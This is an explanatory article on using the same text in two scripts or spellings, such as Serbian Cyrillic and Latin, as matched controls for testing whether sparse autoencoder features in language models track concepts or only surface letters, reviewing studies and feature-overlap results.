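# Script variants of the same text as matched controls for testing interpretability claims

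## Features, concept claims and the idea of changing only the script

A script pair is the same text written in two scripts or spellings, with the language and wording unchanged. The standard example is Serbian, whose speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so the word for "disease" can appear as *bolest* or *болест*. Linguists call one community's use of two scripts for the same language digraphia. Transliteration converts either version into the other using letter correspondences, without translating the text.

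Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI systems, have begun to use script pairs as a control. They usually want to test whether a component of a language model tracks a concept, such as disease, or just the letters in which the concept tends to be written. Writing the same sentence in another script changes the letters but keeps the meaning. Only a handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 do this directly, mainly on Serbian and on romanized Hindi and Arabic (transliterated into the Latin script), and their results seem at first to disagree.

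### From text to labelled features

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and a language model works on these rather than on letters directly. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another, based on the tokens that came before. The numbers at one layer and one token are the model's activations at that point. Gemma-3-27B, the Google model at the centre of the Serbian work, has 62 layers.

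Single numbers in these lists rarely stand for anything a person could name. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their way around the problem was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Written out, the SAE approximates a list of activations x as

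x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present. A penalty during training pushes nearly all of the fᵢ(x) to zero on any given token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAEs that the Serbian studies use. Each feature in these SAEs has its own threshold, below which its output is exactly zero. Researchers say that a feature fires when it exceeds its threshold. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the model is supposed to contain. The more common word is "feature", which makes the match between a learned direction and a concept sound more settled than it is.

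An SAE is trained without labels, so its features come without names. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows one that fires on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and a person who looks at enough such cases will call it an idiom feature. There are far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually have another language model name them. That model receives the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description, called the automatic label. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, publishes these labels, and people who audit or steer models rely on them.

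*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examines, among other cases, feature 8424 at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B. Two different labelling models gave this feature the same label, "diseases and conditions". Read as a claim, the label means that the feature tracks disease, and Karne infers that it should respond to disease content in whatever form it appears.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already defined such claims exactly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, though for single neurons rather than SAE features. They count a label as true if the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. The label "years 2000 to 2003" would therefore be false if the neuron failed to fire on "2001" or if it fired on "pizza". They checked 300 labels that had scored highly on GPT-4's own quality check, which GPT-4 had written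 for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired.

A feature's failure to fire where its label predicts it should is the easier error to overlook, because the feature's top examples include only texts on which it fired. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this error in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by having a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's top examples. Most features fired reliably on the new texts, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of them, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human judges mostly could not tell the texts that a feature had missed from the real examples. The same problem applies to scripts, because if every top example is in English, the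 labelling model receives no evidence about what the feature does in Serbian.

### The rival hypothesis

A feature that fires on texts about disease may be responding to particular strings, such as "disease" and "infection", or to text in the language where those strings occur. In the extreme case, it responds to a single word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) defines a single-token feature as one whose activation comes mostly from one vocabulary item and its variants. With deliberately strict thresholds, only 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 Small qualify.

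Looser dependence on surface cues seems to be much more common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took candidate "reasoning" features, which fired more on worked-out reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They also suggest why SAEs might favour such cues. A recurring word like "wait" needs one active feature, whereas reasoning takes countless forms and would need many weakly active features, each of which the sparsity penalty discourages. In their simplified mathematical model, the part of the varied signal that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions it occupies grows.

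*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of the features in a standard SAE's dictionary track a concept. A feature passed the test if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for. Only 17.2% of 1,000 sampled features passed. The rest are not all string detectors, since a feature with no recognisable pattern also fails, but the low pass rate is a reason not to accept concept labels without checking them.

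Some features respond to the script itself. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. Other features respond to the same concept in different forms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a feature for eyes that fires on prose about eyes in several languages, on the circles that stand for eyes in drawing code, and on the "@" signs in a face made of keyboard characters, though only once the surrounding lines have established a face. Anthropic had earlier described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that fires on mentions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Because both kinds of feature have been found, the claim that a feature represents a concept such as "diseases and conditions" needs evidence for each feature.

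### The prediction

Let s be a sentence, T the operation that rewrites it in the other script, and f(s) the activation of a feature on that sentence. Karne reads f(s) at the last token; Ma and colleagues take the highest value over all tokens. If the feature tracks a concept, and T changes only the script, then

f(s) ≈ f(T(s)).

The feature should either fire with similar strength on both versions or not fire on either. This property is script invariance. It doesn't require exactly equal activations, because the two versions enter the model as different tokens.

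Earlier work on text classifiers formalized a similar idea. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a property Z of a text that should not affect a prediction. They write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else were equal. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment.

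The counterfactual text usually does not exist. Nobody has the review that the same customer would have written in a different mood, so Veitch and colleagues rely on statistical signatures of invariance, which they show to be weaker than counterfactual invariance itself. For Serbian, the counterfactual text is available because the letter correspondences produce the sentence as its writer would have spelled it in the other alphabet. A researcher can then compute f on both versions.

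### Translation and paraphrase as controls

Researchers could also test a disease label by translating the sentence or rewording it, and they often do. Both operations change more than one thing. Karne's design sets out what each comparison holds fixed:

| Texts compared | Script | Language | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | differs | same | same | same |
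| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | same | differs | differs | same |
| English and an English paraphrase | same | same | differs | same |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | differs | differs | differs | same |

In the last column, the letter mapping guarantees sameness of meaning only for the top row. In the other rows, sameness of meaning depends on somebody's judgement. Karne told the language model that wrote the paraphrases not to change "outbreak" to "epidemic" or "may" to "must", which are examples of how a paraphrase can change the meaning.

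The Serbian paraphrases were translated from the English ones, and native speakers still had to correct 88 of the 300, 74 of them because the meaning had changed. When two Serbian speakers judged the same paraphrase, they agreed 77% of the time on whether it needed correcting. Such checks improve the paraphrases but cannot make them as reliable as transliterations, which don't require anyone to judge whether the meaning is preserved.

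This matters when, for example, the disease feature fires on a sentence but not on its paraphrase. Someone defending the label can reply that the paraphrase is no longer quite about disease, or that its emphasis has shifted. Part of the case that Ma and colleagues make against their reasoning features relies on paraphrases that suppress activation, so it is open to the same reply. A script pair rules out that reply, but it is a narrower test and apparently a milder one, since changing the script disturbed the active features less than paraphrasing or changing the language did in Karne's comparisons.

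### What a change of script changes

A writer's intended meaning, the language and the script together determine the characters on the page. The tokenizer turns the characters into tokens, the model turns the tokens into activations layer by layer, and the SAE turns the activations at one layer into features. Transliterating a sentence is an intervention that changes the script and keeps the meaning and language fixed, so any difference in the features must result from the change of script. Comparing Cyrillic and Latin texts gathered from the web would not support the same conclusion, since people who publish in different alphabets may write about different things.

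Script affects the features through the tokens and through the model's familiarity with the written form. The tokenizer gives *bolest* and *болест* no token in common, and it tends to cut Cyrillic text into more pieces. Familiarity depends on how much text in that form was in the training data. It affects how well the trained weights map an unfamiliar sequence of tokens to the same internal state as a familiar one. It is not a separate input, because the model receives the sentence only as tokens.

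McDougall and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from text distributed like Gemma 3's training data, so the rarer script was also less common in the SAE's training. The firing threshold could then exaggerate a small difference, because a feature that is slightly weaker in the rarer script may fall below its threshold and count as inactive.

Neither route involves meaning, which makes the design attractive, but a failed prediction is still ambiguous. Feature 8424 fires on an English sentence about infectious diseases, on its Russian translation and on the Serbian version in Cyrillic, but not on the Serbian version in Latin script. The feature may be narrower than its label, or the model may have failed to infer the idea of disease from the Latin-script tokens, in which case even a perfect disease feature would not have fired.

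### Intervening on activations instead

Transliteration changes only the model's input, while other methods change the computation midway. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the main ones: clamping an activation to a chosen value, patching in a value from a different input, ablating (removing) a component, and steering by adding a vector. The researcher then measures the effect downstream.

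Changing the input shows what makes a feature fire, while changing the feature's activation shows what effect its firing has. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script feature to zero while the model processed Arabic text. The model became worse at predicting the Arabic-script tokens, so the feature contributed to the output.

A unit can encode a concept, in that it fires when the concept is present, without the model using that unit for the task. Huang and colleagues tested for such use with prompts of the form "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. They replaced a neuron's value with its value for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons GPT-4 had labelled played this causal role.

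Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compares the features that fire on each member of a script pair and acknowledges that overlap between them does not establish causation. To address this, Karne proposes activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which components take the value they would have had under a counterfactual input. A script pair already provides such an input, so the same two sentences can serve for both kinds of intervention.

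### Why agreement is not enough

A feature that tracks disease must pass the script test, at least where the model can read both scripts, because changing the alphabet doesn't change whether a sentence is about disease. Many other features also pass. Transliteration leaves digits and punctuation alone, so a feature for full stops can match perfectly across the two versions, and a feature for Serbian text on any subject may match too. A feature that responds only to English words will not fire on either version, which counts as agreement unless the researcher first requires the feature to fire on at least one of them.

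Ma and colleagues set a stricter standard for a reasoning feature: it should fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it should not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it should keep firing on reasoning when the vocabulary and style change. Script invariance covers a small part of the last requirement. The disease feature would still have to not fire on a sentence about a computer virus, in either alphabet.

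## Which writing systems supply matched pairs, and which have been studied

Some writing systems make it easier than others to change only the script of a text. When a conversion is hard to reverse, the converter sometimes has to guess, and a wrong guess can put a different word into the sentence. The model may also process one of the two forms poorly if people rarely write it. If the forms differ in only a few letters, most tokens stay the same, and a feature that detects strings can pass the test as easily as one that tracks a concept.

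Besides Karne's work on Serbian, two papers cover other pairs. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, pair Hindi and Arabic with the Latin spellings people use in everyday writing. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, romanize a wider range of languages with rule-based software. Most of their sentences come from FLORES, a collection of sentences professionally translated into many languages. The models in the table are Gemma, Meta's Llama and Cohere's Aya Expanse, all openly available. Their sizes are parameter counts in millions (M) or billions (B).

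| Pair | Is conversion reversible? | Do people write both forms? | How much changes? | Interpretability studies, models and conversion tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | Nearly always | Yes | Every letter | Karne, *One Language, Two Scripts*: Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), letter mapping. Karne, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*: Gemma 3 (1B, 12B, 27B) and Llama 3.1 8B, cyrtranslit |
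| Kazakh, Uzbek and Crimean Tatar in Cyrillic and Latin | Nearly always | Uzbek yes; the others mostly write one | Every letter | Benchmark scores, not features |
| Simplified and Traditional Chinese | Easy into Simplified, ambiguous into Traditional | Yes, in different places | Some characters | None found |
| Hindi and Urdu | No | Yes, with different vocabulary | Every letter and many words | Work on cross-lingual alignment, not features |
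| Everyday romanized Hindi and Arabic | No, because spelling varies | Yes, mostly informally | Every letter | Gurgurov and colleagues: Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) and Aya Expanse (8B, 32B), pairs from FLORES-200 |
| Rule-based romanization | Depends on the language and on keeping the diacritics | Rarely | Every letter | Verma and colleagues: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B), ICU Transliterator |
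| German before and after 1996, Polish before and after 1936 | Mostly, with word lists | Yes, at different dates | Few words | None found |
| British and American spelling | Mostly, with word lists | Yes, in different places | Few words | Prediction cost and similarity of activations, not features |

### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

*Analysis of the South Slavic Scripts by Run-Length Features of the Image Texture* (2015) calls Serbian the only European standard language with complete digraphia today. Karne says that Serbian speakers use the two alphabets about equally often in everyday life, but gives no counts.

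Serbian Cyrillic can always be converted to Latin by looking up each letter. The *Table of Correspondences for Serbian*, from the US government's mapping agency (NGA), lists 30 Cyrillic letters. Most correspond to a single Latin letter, but љ becomes lj, њ becomes nj and џ becomes dž. *Љубав* ("love"), which has five letters, therefore becomes *ljubav*, which has six.

Converting Latin to Cyrillic is harder. Latin nj usually stands for њ, as in *njiva* ("field", *њива*), but in *injekcija* ("injection", *инјекција*) the n and the j are separate letters. Similarly, dž is one Cyrillic letter in *patlidžan* ("aubergine", *патлиџан*) but two in *nadživeti* ("to outlive", *надживети*), where the prefix *nad-* is attached to a word that starts with ž. A letter table cannot tell these cases apart. The *pravopis* converter on npm, a public registry of code, handles all four words correctly because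 it also applies spelling rules. Latin text from the web can be ambiguous in another way, because writers occasionally use dj for đ, according to NGA.

Karne describes the conversion as lossless, which is therefore only nearly true. The exceptions do little harm to Karne's own data, because both studies converted Cyrillic text to Latin, which requires no guessing. However, *One Language, Two Scripts* tested the mapping by converting Latin text to Cyrillic and back, which can miss errors. A naive converter would turn *injekcija* into the misspelling *ињекција* and then back into *injekcija*, so the result would match the original despite the error. A test that started from *инјекција* would catch it.

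Foreign names are another problem. *The integration of foreign words from European languages* notes that Cyrillic writing systems spell foreign words by native pronunciation rules, whereas Latin ones can keep the foreign spelling. *Шекспир* converts to *Šekspir*, but a Latin-script writer might have kept *Shakespeare*. So the converted sentence is sometimes correct Serbian but not quite what that writer would have written. About two thirds of the 300 sentences in Karne's later study come from news and travel writing, where foreign names are common.

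Serbian in Latin script also looks more like Croatian than Serbian in Cyrillic does. According to Interscript's *Romanization Table*, a runnable copy of the table that American libraries use, the Latin alphabet for Serbian is the same as the Croatian one. A model therefore learns these spellings partly from Croatian text.

A converter can produce pairs that aren't natural. *CHALIS* (2026), a dataset of difficult cases for language identification software, uses the same cyrtranslit library to convert Serbian, Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian and Ukrainian into Latin letters. Of the five, only Serbian has a standard Latin alphabet in general use alongside its Cyrillic one.

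### Kazakh, Uzbek and Crimean Tatar

Several Turkic languages come close to the Serbian case. Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025) built *TUMLU*, a benchmark of school-level questions in eight Turkic languages. They produced each Kazakh, Uzbek and Crimean Tatar question in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and describe the conversion error rate as negligible.

They also say that speakers actively use both alphabets in all three languages, but the word counts they cite from FineWeb 2, a large web corpus, support this only for Uzbek, which has 617 million words in Latin script and 492 million in Cyrillic. Kazakh has 1.8 billion Cyrillic words and no Latin ones. The zero may partly reflect how the corpus sorts text by language and script, but a Kazakh pair evidently matches a familiar form with a rare one. Crimean Tatar has about eleven Latin words for each Cyrillic one. Kazakh also has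 an Arabic-script form with well-established standards, and *CHALIS* includes Kazakh text converted from Cyrillic by existing conversion scripts.

Isbarov and colleagues compared models' answers, not their activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their tests, answered 67.9% of the Uzbek questions correctly in Cyrillic and 68.6% in Latin. On Crimean Tatar, it scored 66.1% in Cyrillic and 80.0% in Latin. Uzbek looks like the best candidate for repeating the Serbian experiments, because a feature missing in one script would be harder to attribute to the model reading that script poorly. But such experiments need a model whose activations can be inspected. Gemma 2 27B, a predecessor of the model in the Serbian work, scored only 39.4% in Cyrillic and 36.9% in Latin on the Uzbek questions, where guessing among four choices would give about 25%. Newer open models may do better.

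### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Chinese has two standard character sets. Simplified is the norm in mainland China, and Traditional is the norm in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Converting Traditional text to Simplified mostly means looking up characters in a table. Converting Simplified to Traditional can be ambiguous. *2kenize* (A and Augenstein, 2020) cites an estimate that 12% of Simplified characters have more than one Traditional counterpart.

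The simplified character 发, for example, corresponds to traditional 發 in words about developing or issuing something and to 髮 in words about hair. A and Augenstein discuss the phrase 维护发展中国家共同利益, "safeguarding the common interests of developing countries". Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a converter has to find the word boundaries. If it splits off 发展 ("develop") as a word, it correctly outputs 發, but if it groups 护发 ("hair care") instead, it outputs 髮 and the phrase no longer makes sense. On 12,000 sentences from news and literature, a simple dictionary converter got 55.6% entirely right, the widely used OpenCC got 85.3%, and A and Augenstein's own system got 92.4%.

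Even the lowest of these error rates is too high for a control that must preserve the wording exactly. A researcher can avoid most of the errors by starting from Traditional text, just as Karne starts from Cyrillic. In both languages, this direction is safer because the conversion merges distinctions and doesn't have to restore them.

Regional usage is harder to handle. In one of A and Augenstein's examples, the name Kennedy is 肯尼迪 in the Simplified sentence but 甘迺迪 in the correct Traditional version, which character-by-character conversion would not produce. As with foreign names in Serbian, converted text can differ from what local writers would choose.

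The change is also less complete than in Serbian. In the phrase about developing countries, only four of the eleven characters differ between the two versions, and the last four characters, 共同利益 ("common interests"), are identical. A feature that responded only to that string would fire on both versions and pass the test. A method that reads features at the last token, as Karne's does, would read them at unchanged characters.

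There seems to be no feature-level study of Simplified and Traditional Chinese. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compares how language models behave in the two scripts, including how often they select Mainland Chinese or Taiwanese names. It reports that most of the models use noticeably different numbers of tokens for the same name in each script.

### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. People often describe them as one language in two scripts, which would make them a much larger version of the Serbian case. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) calls them mostly mutually intelligible and says they can be seen historically as two standardized dialects of Hindustani.

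Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar but not all of their vocabulary. *Implementation of Rule Based Algorithm for Sandhi-Vicheda Of Compound Hindi Words* (2009) notes that Hindi draws heavily on Sanskrit, and Urdu on Persian and Arabic. Munshi Premchand wrote his story "The Chess Players" in both languages, and *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (2022) recommends comparing the two versions as the best way to see the difference. If even the same author telling the same story chose different words, a Hindi text and its Urdu counterpart are closer to a translation than to the same text in two scripts.

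*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) tested the "one language" view with models trained to score translations as human judges would. On translations into Hindi, the model trained on Hindi ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the judges, and the model trained on Urdu ratings had a correlation of 0.48. On translations into Urdu, the two models did about equally well, at 0.39 and 0.40. The Hindi result is fairly weak evidence against treating the languages as interchangeable, because the quality of the ratings could also explain it.

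A researcher could keep the wording fixed by transliterating a Hindi sentence into the Urdu script. That script is an abjad, which mainly records consonants, so the conversion would drop vowels that nobody could restore with certainty from the letters alone. *Towards Transliteration between Sindhi Scripts from Devanagari to Perso-Arabic* (2023) reports ambiguous characters and a lack of agreed standards for Sindhi, which also uses both kinds of script. The converted sentence would also keep Sanskrit vocabulary that rarely appears in the Urdu script. Karne cites the differences in vocabulary and the lack of a clean mapping as reasons to prefer Serbian.

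### Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters

Many speakers of Hindi and Arabic type their language in Latin letters, especially in messages and on social media. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) asked annotators about sentences that mix an Indian language with English. The annotators described the Latin-script form of mixed Hindi and English as dominant in informal communication, but they rated the Devanagari versions as slightly more natural. For Urdu and Marathi mixed with English, they rated the Latin-script versions as substantially more natural. These ratings may not apply to sentences without English.

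Everyday romanization has no fixed spelling. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, point out that informal Latin-script text in South Asian languages varies a good deal because these languages have no standard orthography in that script. Writers of Arabizi, the informal Latin-script form of Arabic, also have to supply the short vowels that Arabic script normally leaves out. A sentence therefore has many plausible romanized versions, and converting one back to the native script takes some guesswork.

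Gurgurov and colleagues describe romanized Hindi and Arabizi as naturally occurring variants. People do write this way, but it is less clear that they would write the sentences used in the study. Most of the analysis uses 900 pairs from FLORES-200, which consists of professional translations, and few people would write such sentences in romanized Hindi. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested interventions on 70 pairs of prompts from a separate benchmark. One example in the paper, a question about improving time-management skills, is closer to what a person might type to a chatbot.

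Verma and colleagues avoided variable spelling by using the Unicode Consortium's ICU Transliterator, whose fixed rules give each sentence a single romanized version. Where applicable, they also made a second version without diacritics.

A letter-by-letter scheme writes the Hindi word कौशल ("skill") as *kauśala*, including a final *a* that Devanagari implies but Hindi speakers don't pronounce. The diacritics distinguish Hindi letters that would otherwise merge, so the scheme is largely reversible. Removing them gives *kausala*, which loses some of that information and still doesn't match the usual informal spelling, which is *kaushal* in Gurgurov and colleagues' example of romanized Hindi. Verma and colleagues also include logographic writing, where romanization can't be reversed even with diacritics because many Chinese characters share the same romanized syllable.

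Karne objects that romanized text is a largely synthetic form that models rarely encounter, so romanizing a text changes its naturalness as well as its script. The objection is strong for spellings like *kauśala*, which few people write outside scholarship and library catalogues, but weaker for informal ones like *kaushal*. This difference between the datasets matters when comparing their results with the Serbian ones, because a model could have seen plenty of informal romanized Hindi and still do poorly on the rule-based kind.

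### Spelling reforms

Spelling reforms create pairs within a single alphabet. The German reform of 1996 replaced ß with ss after a short vowel, so *daß* ("that") became *dass*, while *Fuß* ("foot"), which has a long vowel, kept its ß. This rule accounts for over 90% of the words the reform changed, according to *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues, 2014). A word list is enough to convert most texts in either direction.

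The Polish reform of 1936 changed spellings such as *egzystencya* ("existence") to *egzystencja* and *Anglja* ("England") to *Anglia*. In *Two Approaches to Diachronic Normalization of Polish Texts*, Dudzic, Graliński and colleagues (2024) matched 248,645 pairs of paragraphs from old and modernized editions of 87 novels. Publishers printed both forms, so neither is artificial. About 65% of the pairs were identical, even though the modern editions also reflect spelling changes other than those of 1936. The rule-based converter that Dudzic and colleagues tested had a word error rate of 4.7% on the full dataset, measured against the modern editions.

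Such pairs would make an easy test because most tokens are the same in both versions, and many sentences don't change at all. A researcher would have to select sentences with altered words and measure the features at or after those words.

Old spelling also indicates roughly when a text was written. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues tracked the switch to ss in a large collection of digitized books. In their fitted curve, the share of old spellings is proportional to e^(−0.229t), where t is the number of years since the reform, so it halves about every three years and falls to about a tenth of its starting value after ten. A model trained on both spellings could reasonably treat *daß* as a sign of an older text, and a feature for older writing might then fire on only the old-spelling version of a pair. A naive test would count this correct response to the date as a failure of script invariance.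 No feature-level study of a spelling reform seems to exist so far.

### British and American spelling

British and American spelling raises the same problem, with place instead of date. For the largest recent comparison, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 matched British and American forms. Some of these pairs are different words, so only the spelling differences, such as *realise* and *realize*, can supply script pairs in the strict sense.

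Converting between British and American spelling takes a word list, and the direction matters. British *cheque* always becomes American *check*, but American *check* becomes *cheque* only when it refers to a payment. As with Chinese and Serbian, it is safer to start from the version that makes more distinctions.

British and American spellings share an alphabet, but the American ones are more common in training data. In the six training corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei audited, the American spelling made up 73% to 87% of a pair's occurrences on average. Eight of the nine tokenizers they tested used more tokens for British spellings, by 2.85% to 5.42%. To remove the effect of token count, they compared sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. They measured loss as the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives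 each token after the ones before it. All ten models they tested had a higher loss on the British versions.

The closest they came to comparing features was checking whether the model represented the paired sentences as having the same meaning. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found that the averages for the British and American versions were more similar to each other than to those for versions with altered characters or for unrelated sentences. This supports using such pairs as controls, but averaging over a whole sentence can hide a change in a single feature.

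In an earlier study, Nielsen and colleagues tested how the spelling of one word affects the spelling that T5 and GPT-2, two language models from 2019, predict for another. They used sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and compared the probabilities of the British and American spellings of a word like *harbour* in the gap. After an American word, T5 gave the American spelling 86% of the probability on average. After a British word, it gave the British spelling 61%, which fell to 52% when ten neutral words came in between. For GPT-2, the figure fell similarly, from 64% to 51%.

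These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment matters for using spelling as a control because a British spelling early in a sentence changed the probabilities of later words. The two versions were therefore not equivalent inputs, even though they meant the same thing. Nielsen and colleagues also tried invented words such as *glavour* and *glavor*. After a real British word, T5 gave the British-looking form only 44% of the probability, which suggests that it had mostly learned which particular words go together and had only weakly learned the general spelling pattern.

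## Comparing the features active for one sentence in two scripts

Script invariance is a property of a single feature, but a researcher can also list all the SAE features that fire on each version of a sentence and measure how much the two lists overlap. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) did this with 30 Serbian sentences, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, June 2026) repeated it with 300 sentences and different SAEs. In both studies, most of the active features in the largest model stayed active when the script changed. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many features two different Serbian sentences would share.

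### From two sentences to one number

For one sentence and one layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Transliterate the Cyrillic sentence into Latin script.
2. Run the model on each version separately.
3. Take the activations at the last token of each version.
4. Encode them with the SAE for that layer.
5. List the features whose output is above zero. This list is the active set.
6. Divide the number of features in both active sets by the number in at least one of them.
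7. Do the same for pairs of unrelated sentences, to get a baseline.

Step 6 gives the Jaccard similarity. For active sets A and B, it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Karne averages J over all the sentences in a dataset.

The March study counted a feature as active when its output was above 0.1 instead of above zero, which should make no practical difference. Karne later published thresholds for one layer, and the lowest was about 201, so a feature's output at that layer was either zero or far above 0.1.

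At that layer, layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, a text had 22.4 active features on average. Suppose that the two versions of a sentence have 22 each and share 16. Then 22 + 22 − 16 = 28 features are active in at least one version, and J = 16/28 ≈ 0.57. The versions share 73% of their features, but J is lower because the denominator includes the six unshared features from each side. In general, if both sets have n features and share k of them, then J = k/(2n − k), which rearranges to

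k/n = 2J/(1 + J).

A Jaccard similarity of 0.58 therefore means that about 73% of the features are shared, and 0.28 means about 44%. The percentages below are approximate because they are converted from averages of J.

If the sets differ in size, the formula gives the number of shared features relative to the average size of the two sets, and J cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. Across languages, this limit can be far below 1. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes an SAE for a small multilingual model in which an average token activated about 90 features in Gujarati, 143 in English and 645 in Irish. Even if every feature active on an English token were also active on its Irish counterpart, J would be only 143/645, or 0.22. Two spellings of one Serbian sentence are unlikely to differ that much, but active sets of 18 and 26 features would still limit J to 0.69.

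The baseline in step 7 is necessary because unrelated sentences share far more features than they would by chance. Two random sets of 22 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would have 22²/16,384 ≈ 0.03 features in common on average, so J would be close to zero. In Karne's studies, J for unrelated sentences ranges from about 0.13 to nearly 0.5. Some features evidently fire on many texts, perhaps because they respond to Serbian, to written prose or to the full stop at the end.

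### Thirty sentences in five models

Karne's March dataset has 30 triplets, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The English sentences are 7 to 13 words long and cover topics such as nature and daily activities. Karne translated them into Serbian Cyrillic with Google Translate and used the letter mapping to produce the Latin versions, for a total of 270 texts including the English. Karne then ran the texts through five sizes of Gemma 3 and examined three or four layers of each, using SAEs with 65,536 features.

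Averaged over all models and layers, the features active for the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The same comparison for the paraphrases gave 0.59. An original in one script and an unrelated sentence in the other had a similarity of 0.28. Same-sentence and unrelated pairs can be compared fairly because both change the script and stay in Serbian. The shared fraction rises from about 44% for unrelated sentences to 73% for the same sentence.

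Part of that increase could come from the words and part from the meaning. To separate them, Karne compared each original with its paraphrase in the other script and found a J of 0.47, or about 64% of features shared. Roughly two thirds of the increase in J over unrelated sentences (0.19 of 0.30) remained when both the script and the wording changed.

Karne uses the same comparison as evidence against memorization. Some texts probably appear in the training data in both alphabets, and a model might have learned to treat such pairs alike without representing what they mean. An original in one script and its paraphrase in the other would rarely appear together. This argues against memorized sentences, though the test sentences were freshly translated and unlikely to be in the training data anyway. The argument is weaker against learned links between individual words. A model that had learned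 that *bolest* and *болест* are interchangeable would also produce overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase wherever they shared words.

The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, each value for a paraphrase or an unrelated sentence is the mean of the two Serbian versions that Karne reports:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Paraphrase, other script | Unrelated, same script | Unrelated, other script |
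|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the features active for a sentence in the two alphabets have a Jaccard similarity of 0.50. That is only 0.08 higher than for unrelated sentences in different alphabets, and about the same as for unrelated sentences in the same alphabet. The 0.50 is therefore weak evidence of invariance, since almost all of it is overlap that any two Serbian sentences have. In the 27B model, the similarity is 0.44 higher than for unrelated sentences.

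More than half of that growth comes from the falling baseline. The overlap between versions of the same sentence rises by 0.15 from the smallest model to the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts falls by 0.21. Karne interprets the whole pattern as larger models developing more robust script-invariant representations. That seems right for the gap, but each model has its own SAEs, so some of the baseline's fall may reflect how finely they divide the activations.

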